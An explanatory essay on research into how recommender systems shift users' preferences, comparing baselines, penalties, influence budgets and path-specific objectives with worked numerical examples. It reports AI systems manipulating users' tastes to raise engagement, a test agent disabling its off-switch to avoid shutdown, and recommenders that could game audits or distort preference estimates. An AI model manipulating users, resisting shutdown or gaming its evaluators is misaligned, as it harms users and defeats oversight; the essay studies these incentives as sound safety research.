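The auditor could also add up the daily gaps and limit the total, which is the idea behind influence budgets. In this example the total is 100, which is correct, but in other cases it can be far too high. Suppose a feed holds someone's interest at 50 when it would otherwise settle at 0, and on any day without the feed her interest would fall a tenth of the way to 0. The daily gap is 5 points, so the total after 100 days is 500, although she was never more than 50 points from her baseline.

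A compromise is to branch from a fixed time before the present. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of methods for limiting an AI system's effects, discusses a baseline that looks ahead over a limited window. It finds that this baseline still allows offsetting within the window and misses effects that arrive later, but suggests that it may be an acceptable middle ground because people often want short-term effects undone. An auditor who always branched from 30 days earlier would catch the feed in the table on day 3. However, a feed that moved someone 0.05 points a day would never show a gap of more than 1.5 points, even after two years, when it would have moved them by about 36.

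### Effects that arrive later

Some actions have delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact at the next step. By the time it lands, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at the last step, so the simple stepwise baseline never counts the damage.

A recommender can do something similar by suggesting accounts to follow. Suppose the default is a chronological feed, and Maya follows a political commentator the recommender suggests. Her interest is the same the next day, but his posts raise it by 10 points over the next six months. The chronological feed would also have shown her his posts on each of those days because she follows him, so the recommender appears to have had no effect. This may have happened on X, where Gauthier and colleagues found that people kept following the accounts they had discovered through the algorithm.

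The usual remedy is an *inaction rollout*. The designer simulates the default feed from two starting points, one where Maya follows the commentator and one where she doesn't, and compares the results. The recommender is then penalized for the 10 points on the day it makes the suggestion. The simulation requires a model of how people change, which Carroll and colleagues' Algorithm 1 could in principle provide.

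The result depends on how far ahead the designer looks and how much weight later effects get. Turner and colleagues compare the two worlds at a single future step, which misses anything that happens afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) average over all future steps but give later ones less weight. If each day counts 1% less than the day before, a 10-point rise that appears after 180 days and then lasts counts as only 1.6 points, so an auditor with a limit of 2 points would not flag it.

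Without rollouts, the stepwise penalty also assumes that the system can act at the next step instead. Turner and colleagues tested an agent that would be shut down unless it disabled its off-switch within two steps. Disabling the switch immediately incurred a penalty of only 1, because an agent that waited one step could still disable it. Compared with being shut down, the penalty would have been 250 under their settings. The version without rollouts failed this test. A feed can likewise show tomorrow any video it holds back today, so holding the video back for one day appears to make little difference.

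Rollouts don't give a system any reason to correct its mistakes. In Vika's post, a self-driving car has to accelerate to reach its destination, but if it then does nothing, it will run a red light and hit a pedestrian. The rollout penalises the car for the collision when it accelerates, whether or not it later brakes. Once the car is moving, hitting the pedestrian is the default, so braking doesn't reduce the penalty and may add to it. In Maya's case, the recommender incurs a single penalty for its suggestion. If the commentator's posts later make her miserable, it has no reason to suggest that she unfollow him. With a baseline that branches at first use, it would keep incurring penalties until her interest returned to the baseline.

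### Long-time users and children

Starting the baseline at a person's first use of the system is easiest when researchers know what her preferences were then, but most users joined long before anyone thought of auditing the platform. Researchers can try to use a model to infer her initial preferences from her later choices, but the baseline path also becomes harder to estimate as it gets longer.

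Over ten years, chance has a large effect on what a person comes to like. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) describe a visitor who has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. They argue that a robot's effects should be measured against what would have happened in that particular case, not against an average of the visits where the vase breaks and the visits where it doesn't. For Maya, this means that both paths should include the same election and the same new job. But if she found the job through an account the feed recommended, including it in the baseline path would remove part of the feed's effect. If the job can vary, the baseline path may lead to a very different life, and most of the difference in her preferences may be due to chance.

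*SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a test environment for side effects, simulates many outcomes after the agent has acted and many in which it did nothing, then compares the two distributions. A platform could similarly compare the distribution of preferences among its users with the distribution in a control group.

Starting the comparison later avoids reconstructing a long history without the AI, but the default becomes strange. For someone who has used a chatbot daily for years, "doing nothing" from today means that the chatbot suddenly stops replying. Lindner and colleagues point out that inaction isn't always safe, since a self-driving car that does nothing on a motorway will probably crash. If the sudden stop makes the user lonely, the baseline includes that loneliness, so continuing the conversations looks beneficial even if the chatbot made the user dependent on it.

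A child's starting preferences are a weak predictor of her later ones. Suppose an adult's preferences correlate at 0.9 with her preferences a year earlier and a child's at 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. If each year depends only on the year before, the correlation with the starting point after eight years is 0.43 for the adult but only 0.06 for the child. These numbers are invented, but a sixteen-year-old has less in common with herself at eight than a forty-year-old has with herself at thirty-two. The first-use baseline for a teenager who joined at eight is therefore close to the average for similar sixteen-year-olds who never joined, and few of them exist where almost every child has an account. Branching a year ago gives a more reliable estimate, but it leaves out seven years of influence at the age when it may matter most.

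### Audits, training penalties and claims of harm

An audit should start the comparison at a fixed date in the past, because slow changes are among the main things it has to detect. For new users this can be the day they join, when the platform can also randomly assign them to a feed. For long-time users, the date the platform introduced its current algorithm is more practical, although the audit will then leave out the effects of earlier algorithms. *SafeLife 1.0* also uses the inaction baseline for testing, on the grounds that it makes the most sense at the end of an episode. Offsetting is less of a problem here because the auditor only measures the system, but the problem returns if the platform trains its recommender to pass the audit.

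For a training penalty, the stepwise baseline with rollouts is probably the better choice for most feeds. It doesn't reward a system for undoing changes people value, and the designer can calculate it from the person's current state alone. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses a stepwise baseline partly because it doesn't penalise one action repeatedly. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on Turner and colleagues' penalty, which compares each action with a default. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) also restart the comparison at each decision when training with a default action. Krakovna and colleagues recommended the inaction baseline in 2020, but their remedy for offsetting requires the designer to specify a goal, and most feeds don't have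 one that can be specified. A system trained with the stepwise baseline would still need a separate audit with an earlier branching point to catch small changes that add up.

For a claim of harm, the comparison should begin when the disputed conduct began. If Maya says that an algorithm introduced in 2023 damaged her, the comparison is with how she would be now if the platform had never introduced it. Evidence that turning the algorithm off last month would have made no difference to her would not settle her claim, because the X experiment suggests that an algorithm's effects may continue after it is turned off.

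## Penalising shifts that leave the safe range

Once a designer has picked a baseline and a starting date, a program can try to calculate the gap between a person's actual and baseline preferences. The designer then has to decide how large a gap to accept and how heavily to penalise the system for exceeding it. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues proposed subtracting a penalty from engagement during training. In 2026, Kanwal and Tran proposed a hard limit that applies no matter how much engagement the system could gain by breaking it.

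### Why trust only a few changes

Carroll and colleagues treat a preference change as more suspect the further it departs from the safe shifts, the few changes they are willing to trust, without trying to say which changes are bad. The list they test has the two entries already described, no change and natural preference shifts. They know the list is incomplete, so the method also penalises some harmless or welcome changes.

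Penalising every shift outside the safe range is a risk-averse approach, and whether it does more good than harm depends on the shifts it prevents. Suppose 100 users shift outside the range. Ninety of the shifts do 1 unit of good each, and ten do 20 units of harm each. Preventing all of them gives up 90 units of good to avoid 200 units of harm. If each harmful shift did only 5 units of harm, preventing them all would give up 90 units to avoid 50. The case for the penalty is stronger for an entertainment feed, whose users didn't ask it to change them, than for a language course, where most changes are the purpose of the product.

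The approach also depends on the listed changes being safe. If a woman was already gambling more each month when she joined a platform, her natural shift may be towards even more gambling. A system that kept her on that course would receive no penalty.

### A distance that can be negative

To penalise a departure from the list, a designer has to measure it. The sum that Carroll and colleagues used with the frozen baseline works for any safe shift. They call it D:

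D = Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · u*ₜ],

where u*ₜ is the preference vector the person would have had at step t under the safe shift, and xₜ and uₜ are again the item she chose and her actual preferences.

In the simulation, an item's value is the cosine of the angle between it and the user's preferences. Suppose a feed has moved a user's preferences to 160 degrees, when the safe shift would have left them at 100. They are now 60 degrees from the baseline, but how much each choice adds to D depends on the item she picks.

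| Item | Value at 160° (actual) | Value at 100° (safe) | Added to D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220° | 0.50 | −0.50 | 1.00 |
| 150° | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| 130° | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 110° | 0.64 | 0.98 | −0.34 |

D would be zero if she chose only items at 130 degrees, or if she split her choices evenly between 110 and 150 degrees. For a shift of size g with midpoint m, an item at x adds 2 sin(g/2) sin(x − m) to D, so an item on the safe side of the midpoint reduces D however far the person has moved. An auditor who flagged only high values of D could therefore pass a feed that had shifted everyone by 60 degrees.

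Krakovna and colleagues write side-effect penalties as sums of differences in value, with a summary function applied to each difference. The *absolute difference* counts gains and losses alike, while the *truncated difference* counts changes in one direction and sets the rest to zero. D has no summary function and uses the raw difference.

Taking absolute values would stop the items at 150 and 110 from cancelling out, but the item at 130 would still add nothing. The distance would also have to stop depending on what the person chooses. The reachability measure that Krakovna and colleagues use averages over every state the robot could be in, whether or not it goes there. The equivalent for preferences is to average the absolute gap over every item in the catalogue. With items spread evenly around the circle, a 60-degree shift would then score 0.64 per step whatever the person clicked on.

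An advantage of the raw difference is that errors in the estimates tend to cancel. Taking absolute values turns every error into an apparent shift, as it did with survey noise. A designer with poor estimates might reasonably keep the signed difference and report a second measure next to it.

When the safe shift is uncertain, Carroll and colleagues average D over all the ways it might have gone. Because D is a simple difference, this is the same as measuring the distance from the average safe preference. If a user would have drifted to 0 or 180 degrees with equal probability, the average of those two vectors is zero, which gives every item a value of zero. A user who ended up at 0 degrees and chose items there would then add 1 to D at every step, even though 0 degrees was one of the two outcomes the designer considered safe.

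### From a penalty to three scores

To train a recommender, Carroll and colleagues subtract two distances from long-term engagement, one for each safe shift:

Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ] − ν₁ D(initial) − ν₂ D(natural).

The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much each distance counts. Both distances contain the term xₜ · uₜ, which is engagement itself, so the terms can be collected. Writing u₀ for the person's initial preferences and nₜ for those she would have by step t with random slates, the objective becomes

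Σₜ E[(1 − ν₁ − ν₂) xₜ · uₜ + ν₁ xₜ · u₀ + ν₂ xₜ · nₜ].

Dividing everything by (1 − ν₁ − ν₂) doesn't change which policy is best, as long as that number is positive. This gives the version used in the experiments:

Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ + ν₁′ xₜ · u₀ + ν₂′ xₜ · nₜ], where νᵢ′ = νᵢ / (1 − ν₁ − ν₂).

Carroll and colleagues give all three terms equal weight, so ν₁′ and ν₂′ are both 1. The original weight on each distance is then one third, because (1/3) / (1 − 2/3) = 1. Doubling ν₁′ and ν₂′ would raise the original weights only to 0.4. If the original weights added up to 1, the person's current preferences would drop out of the objective, and if they added up to more, the objective would reward the system for giving people things they currently dislike.

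(The listing of the training algorithm in the paper's appendix adds D to the reward instead of subtracting it. That would reward shifts, so it is almost certainly a misprint.)

After this rearrangement, the penalty is a weighted average of three scores for each chosen item, based on the person's current preferences, her initial preferences, and the preferences she would have had with random slates. Carroll and colleagues describe this as hedging their bets about which of the three captures real value.

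When the penalty averages the distances from the two safe shifts, the system loses some value even if the user follows one of them exactly. Suppose a user starts at 130 degrees and would drift to 80 with random slates, roughly as most of the simulated users did. If she drifts to 80, the system is still penalised because she has moved away from 130. With equal weights, the most it can then get from a single item is 2.75. It could get 2.81 by keeping her at 105 degrees, halfway between the two, although neither safe shift would have put her there. A designer who thought either shift was acceptable would penalise only the smaller of the two distances.

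### What the penalty lets through

With the weights used in the experiments, the penalty cancels two thirds of the extra engagement a shift brings on the items a person chooses. For the reader whose liking for political articles rose from 0.2 to 0.6, if both safe shifts would have left it at 0.2, each political article she reads now brings 0.4 more engagement. The penalty is 0.27, so the system still gains 0.13 per article from the change.

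This problem doesn't arise on the circle, where every preference vector has the same length and nobody can come to like something more intensely without liking its opposite less. If the two safe shifts agree there, all three scores peak when the person's preferences haven't changed. On a real platform, a feed could strengthen a taste a person already has, and the penalised system would have an incentive to do so.

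The penalty works better when a shift turns a dislike into a liking. Bob dislikes conspiracy content and values each showing at −100, but he values it at +100 after the system converts him. If both baselines keep his original preferences, each showing after the conversion scores (100 − 100 − 100)/3, or about −33, so the system does better not to convert him. If he instead came to value each showing at +300, the score would be about +33, and with enough showings, converting him would raise the total score. The penalty therefore stops preventing the shift when the new liking is more than twice as strong as the old dislike.

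Krakovna and colleagues regard this flexibility as a strength. A robot told never to do anything irreversible couldn't make an omelette, however large the reward, because it would have to break eggs. With a penalty, the robot will break the eggs because the reward for the omelette is large enough to outweigh the penalty, but it won't walk through a vase to save a few seconds. This works because the reward is large only when breaking something is part of the task. A reward for engagement is different, since a harmful shift in preferences can bring as many clicks as a welcome one.

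### The simulated recommenders

Carroll and colleagues trained four recommenders on their simulated users, scored each in the three ways, and added the scores together. The results below are averages over 1,000 simulated histories.

| Recommender | Engagement | Same items, initial preferences | Same items, natural preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
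| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The penalty raised the value to users of the long-horizon recommender's items from slightly below zero under both baselines to 6.21 under one and 4.57 under the other. In plots, users' preferences also stayed closer to where they had started and to where random slates would have taken them.

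The penalty reduced the long-horizon system's engagement by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but few companies would agree. The penalised system also collected less engagement than the ordinary myopic one. The figure is weak evidence about real platforms, because Carroll and colleagues built the environment so that shifting users' preferences would increase engagement.

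The penalised myopic recommender kept more of the engagement, getting 17% less than the unpenalised long-horizon recommender. It also got more engagement than the myopic recommender trained on engagement alone. Neither myopic recommender plans ahead, so any effect its slates have on later engagement is accidental, and Carroll and colleagues describe the penalised one's behaviour as somewhat arbitrary.

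Subtracting the columns gives the distances. The penalised long-horizon recommender ended at 0.71 from natural preferences and −0.93 from initial ones. The negative value means that, on average, the items users chose would have suited their original tastes slightly better than their current ones. The recommender may have been showing items close to users' initial preferences while the users drifted away. With a weight of one third, the negative distance adds about 0.31 to the recommender's objective.

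### Judging a system by its own training target

The penalised recommenders were trained to maximise the total in the last column. Their high totals show that the training worked, which isn't guaranteed, but can't show that the resulting shifts are better for users. Similarly, if a company trained a feed on its own definition of user welfare, a high score on that measure wouldn't show that users were better off.

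The comparison between the two unpenalised systems doesn't have this flaw, because neither was trained on the total. The long-horizon system's total was 35% lower than the myopic one's, and the plots show it pushing users further and packing them more tightly into one region. Carroll and colleagues judged that pattern potentially concerning, and asked what it would mean if the circle stood for political views. The total is therefore consistent with their reading of the plots, which is some evidence that it can flag suspicious systems.

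A stronger test would keep one baseline out of training. For example, researchers could train a recommender with a penalty only on the distance between users' actual and initial preferences, then evaluate it on the distance between their actual and natural preferences. They could also use a different distance measure for evaluation, such as the average angle between actual and baseline preferences. The paper reports neither test.

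Carroll and colleagues give each baseline score the same weight as current engagement. If each baseline score instead had a fraction k of that weight, the penalised long-horizon recommender would still have the best total of these four for any k above about 0.23. The penalised myopic recommender would be best between about 0.16 and 0.23. The unpenalised long-horizon recommender, which is trained only on engagement, would be best only if k were below about 0.16, meaning that a person's baseline preferences counted for less than a sixth as much as her current ones.

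### Training on imitation users

A real platform would have to calculate the penalty with a learned model of its users. Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, calculating the recommender's reward from the initial, current and natural preferences that their estimator inferred for each user.

| Long-horizon recommender | True total | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on true users, no penalty | 6.33 | 8.91 |
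| Trained on imitation users, no penalty | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Trained on true users, penalised | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Trained on imitation users, penalised | 15.52 | 15.15 |

Carroll and colleagues trained a recommender with the penalty on imitation users, then tested it on the true ones. It scored 15.52, about 3% less than the one trained on true users. The penalty reduced its engagement by 14%. This is the most encouraging result for anyone who wants to use the method, because the training needed only the kind of data that platforms already have.

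As with the distances, the estimates are less reliable. They understated the penalty's effect and ranked the two penalised systems in the wrong order, with the one trained on imitation users ahead. The difference is small, but a system that learned from a model will probably score well when the same model is used to evaluate it.

With real users, the recommender could also distort the estimate of their initial preferences. The model infers those preferences from a person's choices, which the recommender influences during training. If the recommender found slates that made people's early tastes look more like their current ones, the estimated distance would shrink without any change in the true distance. Carroll and colleagues don't report this happening, but the recommender in their simulation had little room to do it because it could choose among only six kinds of slate.

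### Setting a limit instead

Kanwal and Tran treat *bounded influence* as a condition a system must meet before anyone considers how well it serves people. They do so because they see preference change as normal and are concerned about large or rapid change driven mainly by the system, especially if it leaves the person worse off.

Two limits apply to the gap between the preferences expected under the system and those expected under the reference policy. The total gap over the whole period must not exceed a budget B, and the gap at any single step must not exceed a cap, δmax. If Maya's interest in politics is 12 points above her baseline for 30 days and equal to it otherwise, the shift uses 360 units of the budget, and a cap of 10 would rule the system out.

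| | Carroll and colleagues' penalty | Kanwal and Tran's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Can enough engagement outweigh it? | Yes | No |
| Depends on which items the person chose? | Yes | No |
| Can gaps in opposite directions cancel over time? | Yes | No |
| Tested in a simulation? | Yes | No |

Kanwal and Tran report no experiments, so there is no evidence yet about how much engagement or usefulness a system would lose by staying within the limits. They leave open the choice of distance, budget, cap and reference policy, and say that each involves a judgement about values as well as facts.

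### The cap doesn't limit speed

Kanwal and Tran describe the cap as the largest shift permitted in a single step, meant to limit how quickly preferences change. But their formula caps how far a person is from her baseline at each step. Suppose the cap is 10 points and Maya's baseline interest in politics stays at 20. Her interest could go from 10 to 30 in one step without exceeding the formula's cap, even though it shifted by 20 points.

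| What happens | Largest change in a day | Largest gap from baseline | Within the cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feed that has lowered her interest to 10 raises it to 30 overnight | 20 | 10 | Yes |
| A feed raises her interest from 20 by 0.1 a day for 200 days | 0.1 | 20 | No |
| A feed holds her interest at 20 while her baseline falls gradually to 0 | 0 | 20 | No |

The cap passes the first feed, which changes her most abruptly, and fails the third, which doesn't change her at all. It is right to fail the third feed, which has kept her interested long after she would otherwise have moved on. But to limit speed, a designer has to limit how much the gap changes from one step to the next. The first feed moves the gap from 10 below the baseline to 10 above it, a change of 20, so a speed limit of 5 would catch it. The cap is still necessary because the second feed would stay within that speed limit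 for years.

Another option is to restart the reference policy at every step, as the stepwise baseline does. The cap then does limit the rate of change, but small changes can again add up unnoticed.

The budget counts points multiplied by days, so a shift uses it up for as long as the shift lasts. Suppose the budget is 300 over a year. A feed that raised Maya's interest by 1 point on the first day, with no further change, would use 365 and exceed the limit. A feed that had no effect on her interest for eleven months and then held it 10 points above her baseline for the last 30 days would use exactly 300 and pass, even though she would end the year 10 points above her baseline. A designer could reduce this problem by setting a separate limit on the gap at the end of the year, or by calculating the budget over a moving window.

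It isn't obvious how to choose the numbers. After a year, Maya's interest would have been 12 points higher with a chronological feed than with no feed. If the reference is no feed and the cap is 10 points, the chronological feed exceeds the cap, although many people would call the feed neutral. When the cap is smaller than the difference between two plausible baselines, using one as the reference rules out the other.

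Kanwal and Tran acknowledge a deeper problem with baselines that involve little or no intervention. Some people, such as those with an addiction, are already on a harmful course, and a system may have to change that course to help them. An app that lowered a gambler's interest in betting from 80 to 30 would move it 50 points from the baseline, which would exceed any sensible cap.

Users could also set limits for themselves. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models a person whose opinion would settle between her innate view and the one the recommendations pull her towards. If she clicks less and less, her opinion returns to her innate view, but in the long run she gets nothing from the platform. She can instead decide how much drift she will tolerate and reduce her clicking to stay within it, which lets her keep some of the benefit. On a scale from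 −1 to 1, a person with an innate opinion of 0 and a tolerance of 0.1 would never settle beyond 0.1, even if the recommendations would otherwise take her to 0.4.

Her limit starts from her own opinion, so she doesn't need a reference policy or anyone's cooperation. But she has to notice that she is drifting, which may be hard if the change is gradual. The model also assumes that her innate opinion never changes.

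### Averages that hide opposite shifts

Because Kanwal and Tran compare expected preferences, their measure can miss influence on a whole population as well as on one person. Suppose that without a feed, 1,000 people would each have an interest of 50 in some political cause. The feed pushes 500 of them down to 30 and the other 500 up to 70. The average is still 50, so the measured gap is zero and the feed meets any cap, even though it has moved every user by 20 points and split them into two camps.

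An auditor who applies the limit to real people will probably have to apply it to groups, since a randomised trial can't show a feed's effect on a particular user.

The same trial can still detect most of this if the auditor compares the spread of interests as well as the average. If the control group's interests have a standard deviation of 10, a feed that pushed half the people up by 20 points and half down would give its group a standard deviation of about 22. Comparing the spread would not reveal a feed that moved some people from 40 to 60 and an equal number from 60 to 40, because the group would have the same mix of scores afterwards. To detect a swap, the auditor needs to survey people before the trial and compare those who started with the same score. Those who began at 40 would be at 60 with the feed and still at 40 without it.

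A swap would also count as influence under Carroll and colleagues' 2024 definition, because a path from 40 to 60 differs from one that stays at 40.

Auditors may not need to estimate preferences to apply a limit. When preferences aren't observable, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing what people do in a fixed situation. An auditor could show the feed's users and the control group the same slate, half politics and half sport, and compare the share of each group that picks politics. If 62% of the feed's users do and 55% of the control group, the gap is 7 points. This doesn't require a choice model, but, as Carroll and colleagues point out about measures based on behaviour, it doesn't measure the underlying preferences.

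### A limit of zero

The strictest limit allows no influence at all. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues tried this as one of eight possible training objectives. The system maximises reward, judged by people's preferences at each moment, but may use only policies under which those preferences develop exactly as they would have if it had done nothing. This is stricter than setting Kanwal and Tran's budget to zero, which would still allow the feed that splits people into two camps.

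The rule removes the incentive to change people, but in most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues analysed, the only policy that met the condition and counted as optimal was to do nothing. Their examples are small and leave little room for useful actions that don't affect preferences, so a real recommender might have more freedom. But a chess app that made its users slightly fonder of chess would break the rule, as would nearly any book, teacher or friend if it applied to them.

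## Training a system under baseline preferences

A designer can remove the reward for changing a person's preferences, rather than penalize or limit the change, by scoring the system as if those preferences had followed the baseline. In the earlier example, a feed raised a reader's liking for political articles from 0.2 to 0.6. If the baseline would have left it at 0.2, the designer counts only 0.2 for each political article she reads. The feed then keeps none of the gain from changing her preferences, whereas the equally weighted penalty let it keep a third.

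### Delicate state

Farquhar and colleagues developed this idea with causal influence diagrams, in which points stand for the system's actions, its rewards, and other facts about the world, such as a person's preferences, and arrows run from causes to effects. A system has an *instrumental control incentive* over a fact if controlling that fact is one way it can earn reward. Tom Everitt and co-authors proved in 2021 that a diagram with a single decision allows this incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the action, through the fact, to the reward. For a feed, the chain runs from slates to preferences to clicks. A designer can't stop slates from affecting people, but can break the chain in the calculation of the system's score.

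Farquhar and colleagues propose doing this for what they call *delicate* parts of the world, which are both subtle and manipulable. Something is subtle if it is hard to write a reward for. Political beliefs are an example, since people may disagree about which are better or may not trust a company's engineers to rank them. Something is manipulable if deliberate attempts to influence it can easily do harm. The designer treats everything else as *robust* and lets the system pursue it in the ordinary way. In their recommender experiment, users' preferences are delicate and users' loyalty to the platform is robust, on the view that a platform may earn loyalty by giving good service.

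### Scoring an action with someone else's preferences

Farquhar and colleagues call their score a *path-specific objective*, because it counts only the effects that reach the reward without passing through the delicate state. For a candidate action a, the score is

U(a, π, Z_ā),

where U is the total reward, π is the policy the system expects to follow afterwards, and Z_ā is the course the person's preferences would take if the system chose the *default action* ā instead. The designer calculates it in three steps:

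1. Predict how the person's preferences would develop after the default action.
2. Work out what else would follow from the candidate action, such as what she would see and whether she would stay on the platform, while keeping her preferences on the predicted course.
3. Add up the reward along that path.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Maya values a political video at 0.2 and a cycling video at 0.5, and that watching one political video raises the value of the next to 0.9. Two political videos bring 1.1 in engagement and two cycling videos bring 1.0, so an ordinary long-horizon recommender picks politics. If the default action would leave her tastes unchanged, the path-specific score for two political videos is 0.4, and a recommender that maximizes this score picks cycling.

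The baseline enters only through Z_ā, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate it. The most principled is to simulate how preferences would develop under a trusted default policy, such as a random recommender. If that isn't possible, a designer can use a rule for how preferences usually drift, or assume they stay as they are. In every case the prediction restarts from the person's current state at each decision, like the stepwise baseline. The prediction must not depend, even indirectly, on the action the system is considering, or the system could gain by changing the baseline.

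The 2022 penalty uses a person's baseline preferences to value the items she chooses under her actual preferences. A path-specific objective uses the baseline preferences to determine the choices as well. If a feed turns a man who disliked conspiracy videos into a keen viewer of them, the penalty values each of the many he watches according to his old dislike. The path-specific calculation instead assumes that he rarely clicks on them.

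### Why it neither freezes preferences nor penalises change

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. Taking a long path earns a reward of 1 and taking a short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path, and the agent can push him into a river. An ordinary agent pushes him and collects 10. An agent trained with the path-specific objective calculates its reward as if he will stay on the path whatever it does, so it gains nothing by pushing him and takes the long path.

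If he falls into the river by accident, the agent takes the short path, because its calculation now starts with him in the water. Similarly, if an election raises Maya's interest in politics, a feed trained this way can show her more politics. Unlike a recommender penalised for departures from her starting preferences, it has no incentive to push her interest back down. The method removes the reward for using a change in her preferences as a means to something else, but it doesn't lower the score for causing one, so the feed isn't penalised if it raises her interest by accident.

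This protects people only if their preferences are *stable*, which Farquhar and colleagues define as unlikely to change for the worse through actions that don't aim to change them. They compare such preferences to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right places but stays shut under fumbling or rough handling. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already hear arguments from many directions. But the content that most interests a person with her present views might also radicalise her. A feed with no incentive to radicalise her would then do so anyway, and the next prediction would start from her more radical views.

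A designer can show that preferences are unstable by finding one ordinary policy that harms them. Proving that they are stable is much harder because it requires considering every policy the system might plausibly learn. For recommenders, there is already some evidence that preferences are unstable. The myopic recommender in the 2022 simulation shifted users' preferences without planning to, and the X experiment found effects on opinions that probably nobody had to design.

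### The recommender experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tested the objective in a simulation that David Krueger and co-authors had built in 2020. It has ten types of user and ten types of article, and a population of small neural networks learns to recommend the articles. A user clicks with a probability equal to her interest in the article. Clicks make users of her type visit more often, and seeing a type of article makes users more interested in it. Every ten steps, copies of the best-performing networks replace the worst.

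This replacement creates the incentive to change preferences. Each network learns only to predict clicks, but networks whose users have developed strong and predictable tastes collect more clicks and get copied. Farquhar and colleagues therefore changed only the score that decided which networks to copy. They calculated three versions of it, using users' initial preferences, the preferences users would have had under a random recommender, and preferences that follow a rule under which each user's favourite topic grows slightly more popular at every step.

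All three versions slowed the drift in users' preferences compared with ordinary training, and the random-recommender version did marginally better than the others. The networks predicted clicks about as accurately as before, loyalty changed at about the same rate, and training took less than 15% longer. These are averages over 100 runs of 2,000 steps.

None of the versions stopped the drift, because the simulated users were unstable by design. Even a random recommender changed their preferences somewhat, and an accurate one changed them faster because it showed them the same topics more often. Farquhar and colleagues measured drift from users' starting preferences, so their results include the drift that random articles would have caused. The experiment is good evidence that the method removes one cause of preference change in a simulation, but that cause may not be the main one. Farquhar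 and colleagues don't say whether the remaining drift was bad for users, because they had no account of what users' preferences should have been.

### What an experiment can't identify

A designer can use a randomised trial to find out how a new action would score if the score covers only the next step. The designer measures preferences in a group given the default action, measures what else changes in a group given the candidate action, and combines the two. This generally fails when the score covers several steps, as Farquhar and colleagues explain using a theorem from Chen Avin, Ilya Shpitser and Judea Pearl.

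Training under baseline preferences runs into trouble when an event affects the person's later preferences and also affects the reward by another route. Suppose a feed can recommend a political newsletter. With the recommendation, 60% of users subscribe. Without it, 40% find the newsletter on their own and subscribe. Subscribers become interested in politics, and the reward is 1 for each user who both subscribes and is interested. To score the recommendation, the designer needs to know whether each user would subscribe with the recommendation and whether they would be interested in politics without it. The score therefore counts the people who would subscribe either way.

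If the recommendation never puts anyone off, 40% of users would subscribe with or without it, and the average score is 0.4. If it puts off everyone who would have found the newsletter alone, no user would subscribe in both cases, and the average score is 0. Either way, a trial would show 60% subscribing with the recommendation and 40% without it. A larger trial wouldn't help, because this is Holland's fundamental problem again, and nobody can be observed both with and without the recommendation.

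The designer can estimate baseline preferences by adding an assumption, such as that recommendations never reduce anyone's interest in what is recommended. In a simulation, the designer also knows the rules each user follows and can run both the actual and baseline versions. Farquhar and colleagues point out that even a wrong estimate removes the system's incentive to control preferences, as long as the estimate doesn't depend on the system's action. But a system that predicts Maya's baseline tastes poorly will recommend things that suit neither her actual tastes nor the ones she would have had.

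### Rewards that change

A path-specific objective assumes that the designer has already decided to score the system by baseline preferences. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues compared this decision with the alternatives, using a model they call a *Dynamic Reward MDP*. An ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) consists of the states the world can be in, the actions a system can take, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and a reward function. In a Dynamic Reward MDP, the reward function depends on the person's *cognitive state*, θ, which is everything that affects how she judges what happens, including her preferences, beliefs and moods. The system's actions can change θ as well as the world.

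Every version of the person can judge every event, including events that happen while she is in a different state of mind. The designer therefore has to choose which θ scores each step. In the example of Bob and the conspiracy content, the scores are:

| | Show conspiracy content | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob before the influence | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a believer | 100 | −100 |

Showing Bob the content makes him a believer at the next step, and doing nothing restores his earlier preferences. The *real-time reward* objective scores each step by the preferences Bob has at that moment. Influencing him at every one of H steps earns −100 on the first step and 100 on each of the other H − 1, for a total of 100(H − 2). Doing nothing earns 10H.

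| Steps | Influence every time | Do nothing every time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

At any horizon above 2, the system does best by converting him. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible reward functions, where the change from one to the other is permanent and outcomes don't depend on chance. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, a system with a long enough horizon will always cause the change.

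Adding up real-time rewards can even favour an action that every version of the person opposes. In another of their examples, a person initially values inaction at 5 and influence at 0. After being influenced, she values inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Both versions of her prefer inaction, but the system earns more by influencing her, because 20 points from the later version count for more than 5 from the original. This assumes that both versions use the same scale, which nothing guarantees.

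### Lock-in

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and four of them use a baseline. The simplest, which they call *initial reward*, scores every step by the preferences the person had at the start:

maximise E[Σₜ R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)],

where s is the state of the world, a is the action, and R_θ₀ is the reward function that goes with the initial cognitive state. If Bob starts as his ordinary self, each conspiracy video scores −100 and the system leaves him alone.

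If he is already a believer when the designer records his preferences, each video scores 100, and the system keeps showing them. If a chance encounter then changed his mind, he would rate the videos at −100, but the system would show him more and turn him back into a believer, because it still uses his recorded preferences. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. They also describe a therapy chatbot whose user endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought when the designer learned his preferences. The chatbot would probably keep encouraging those patterns, even if he had been about to question them.

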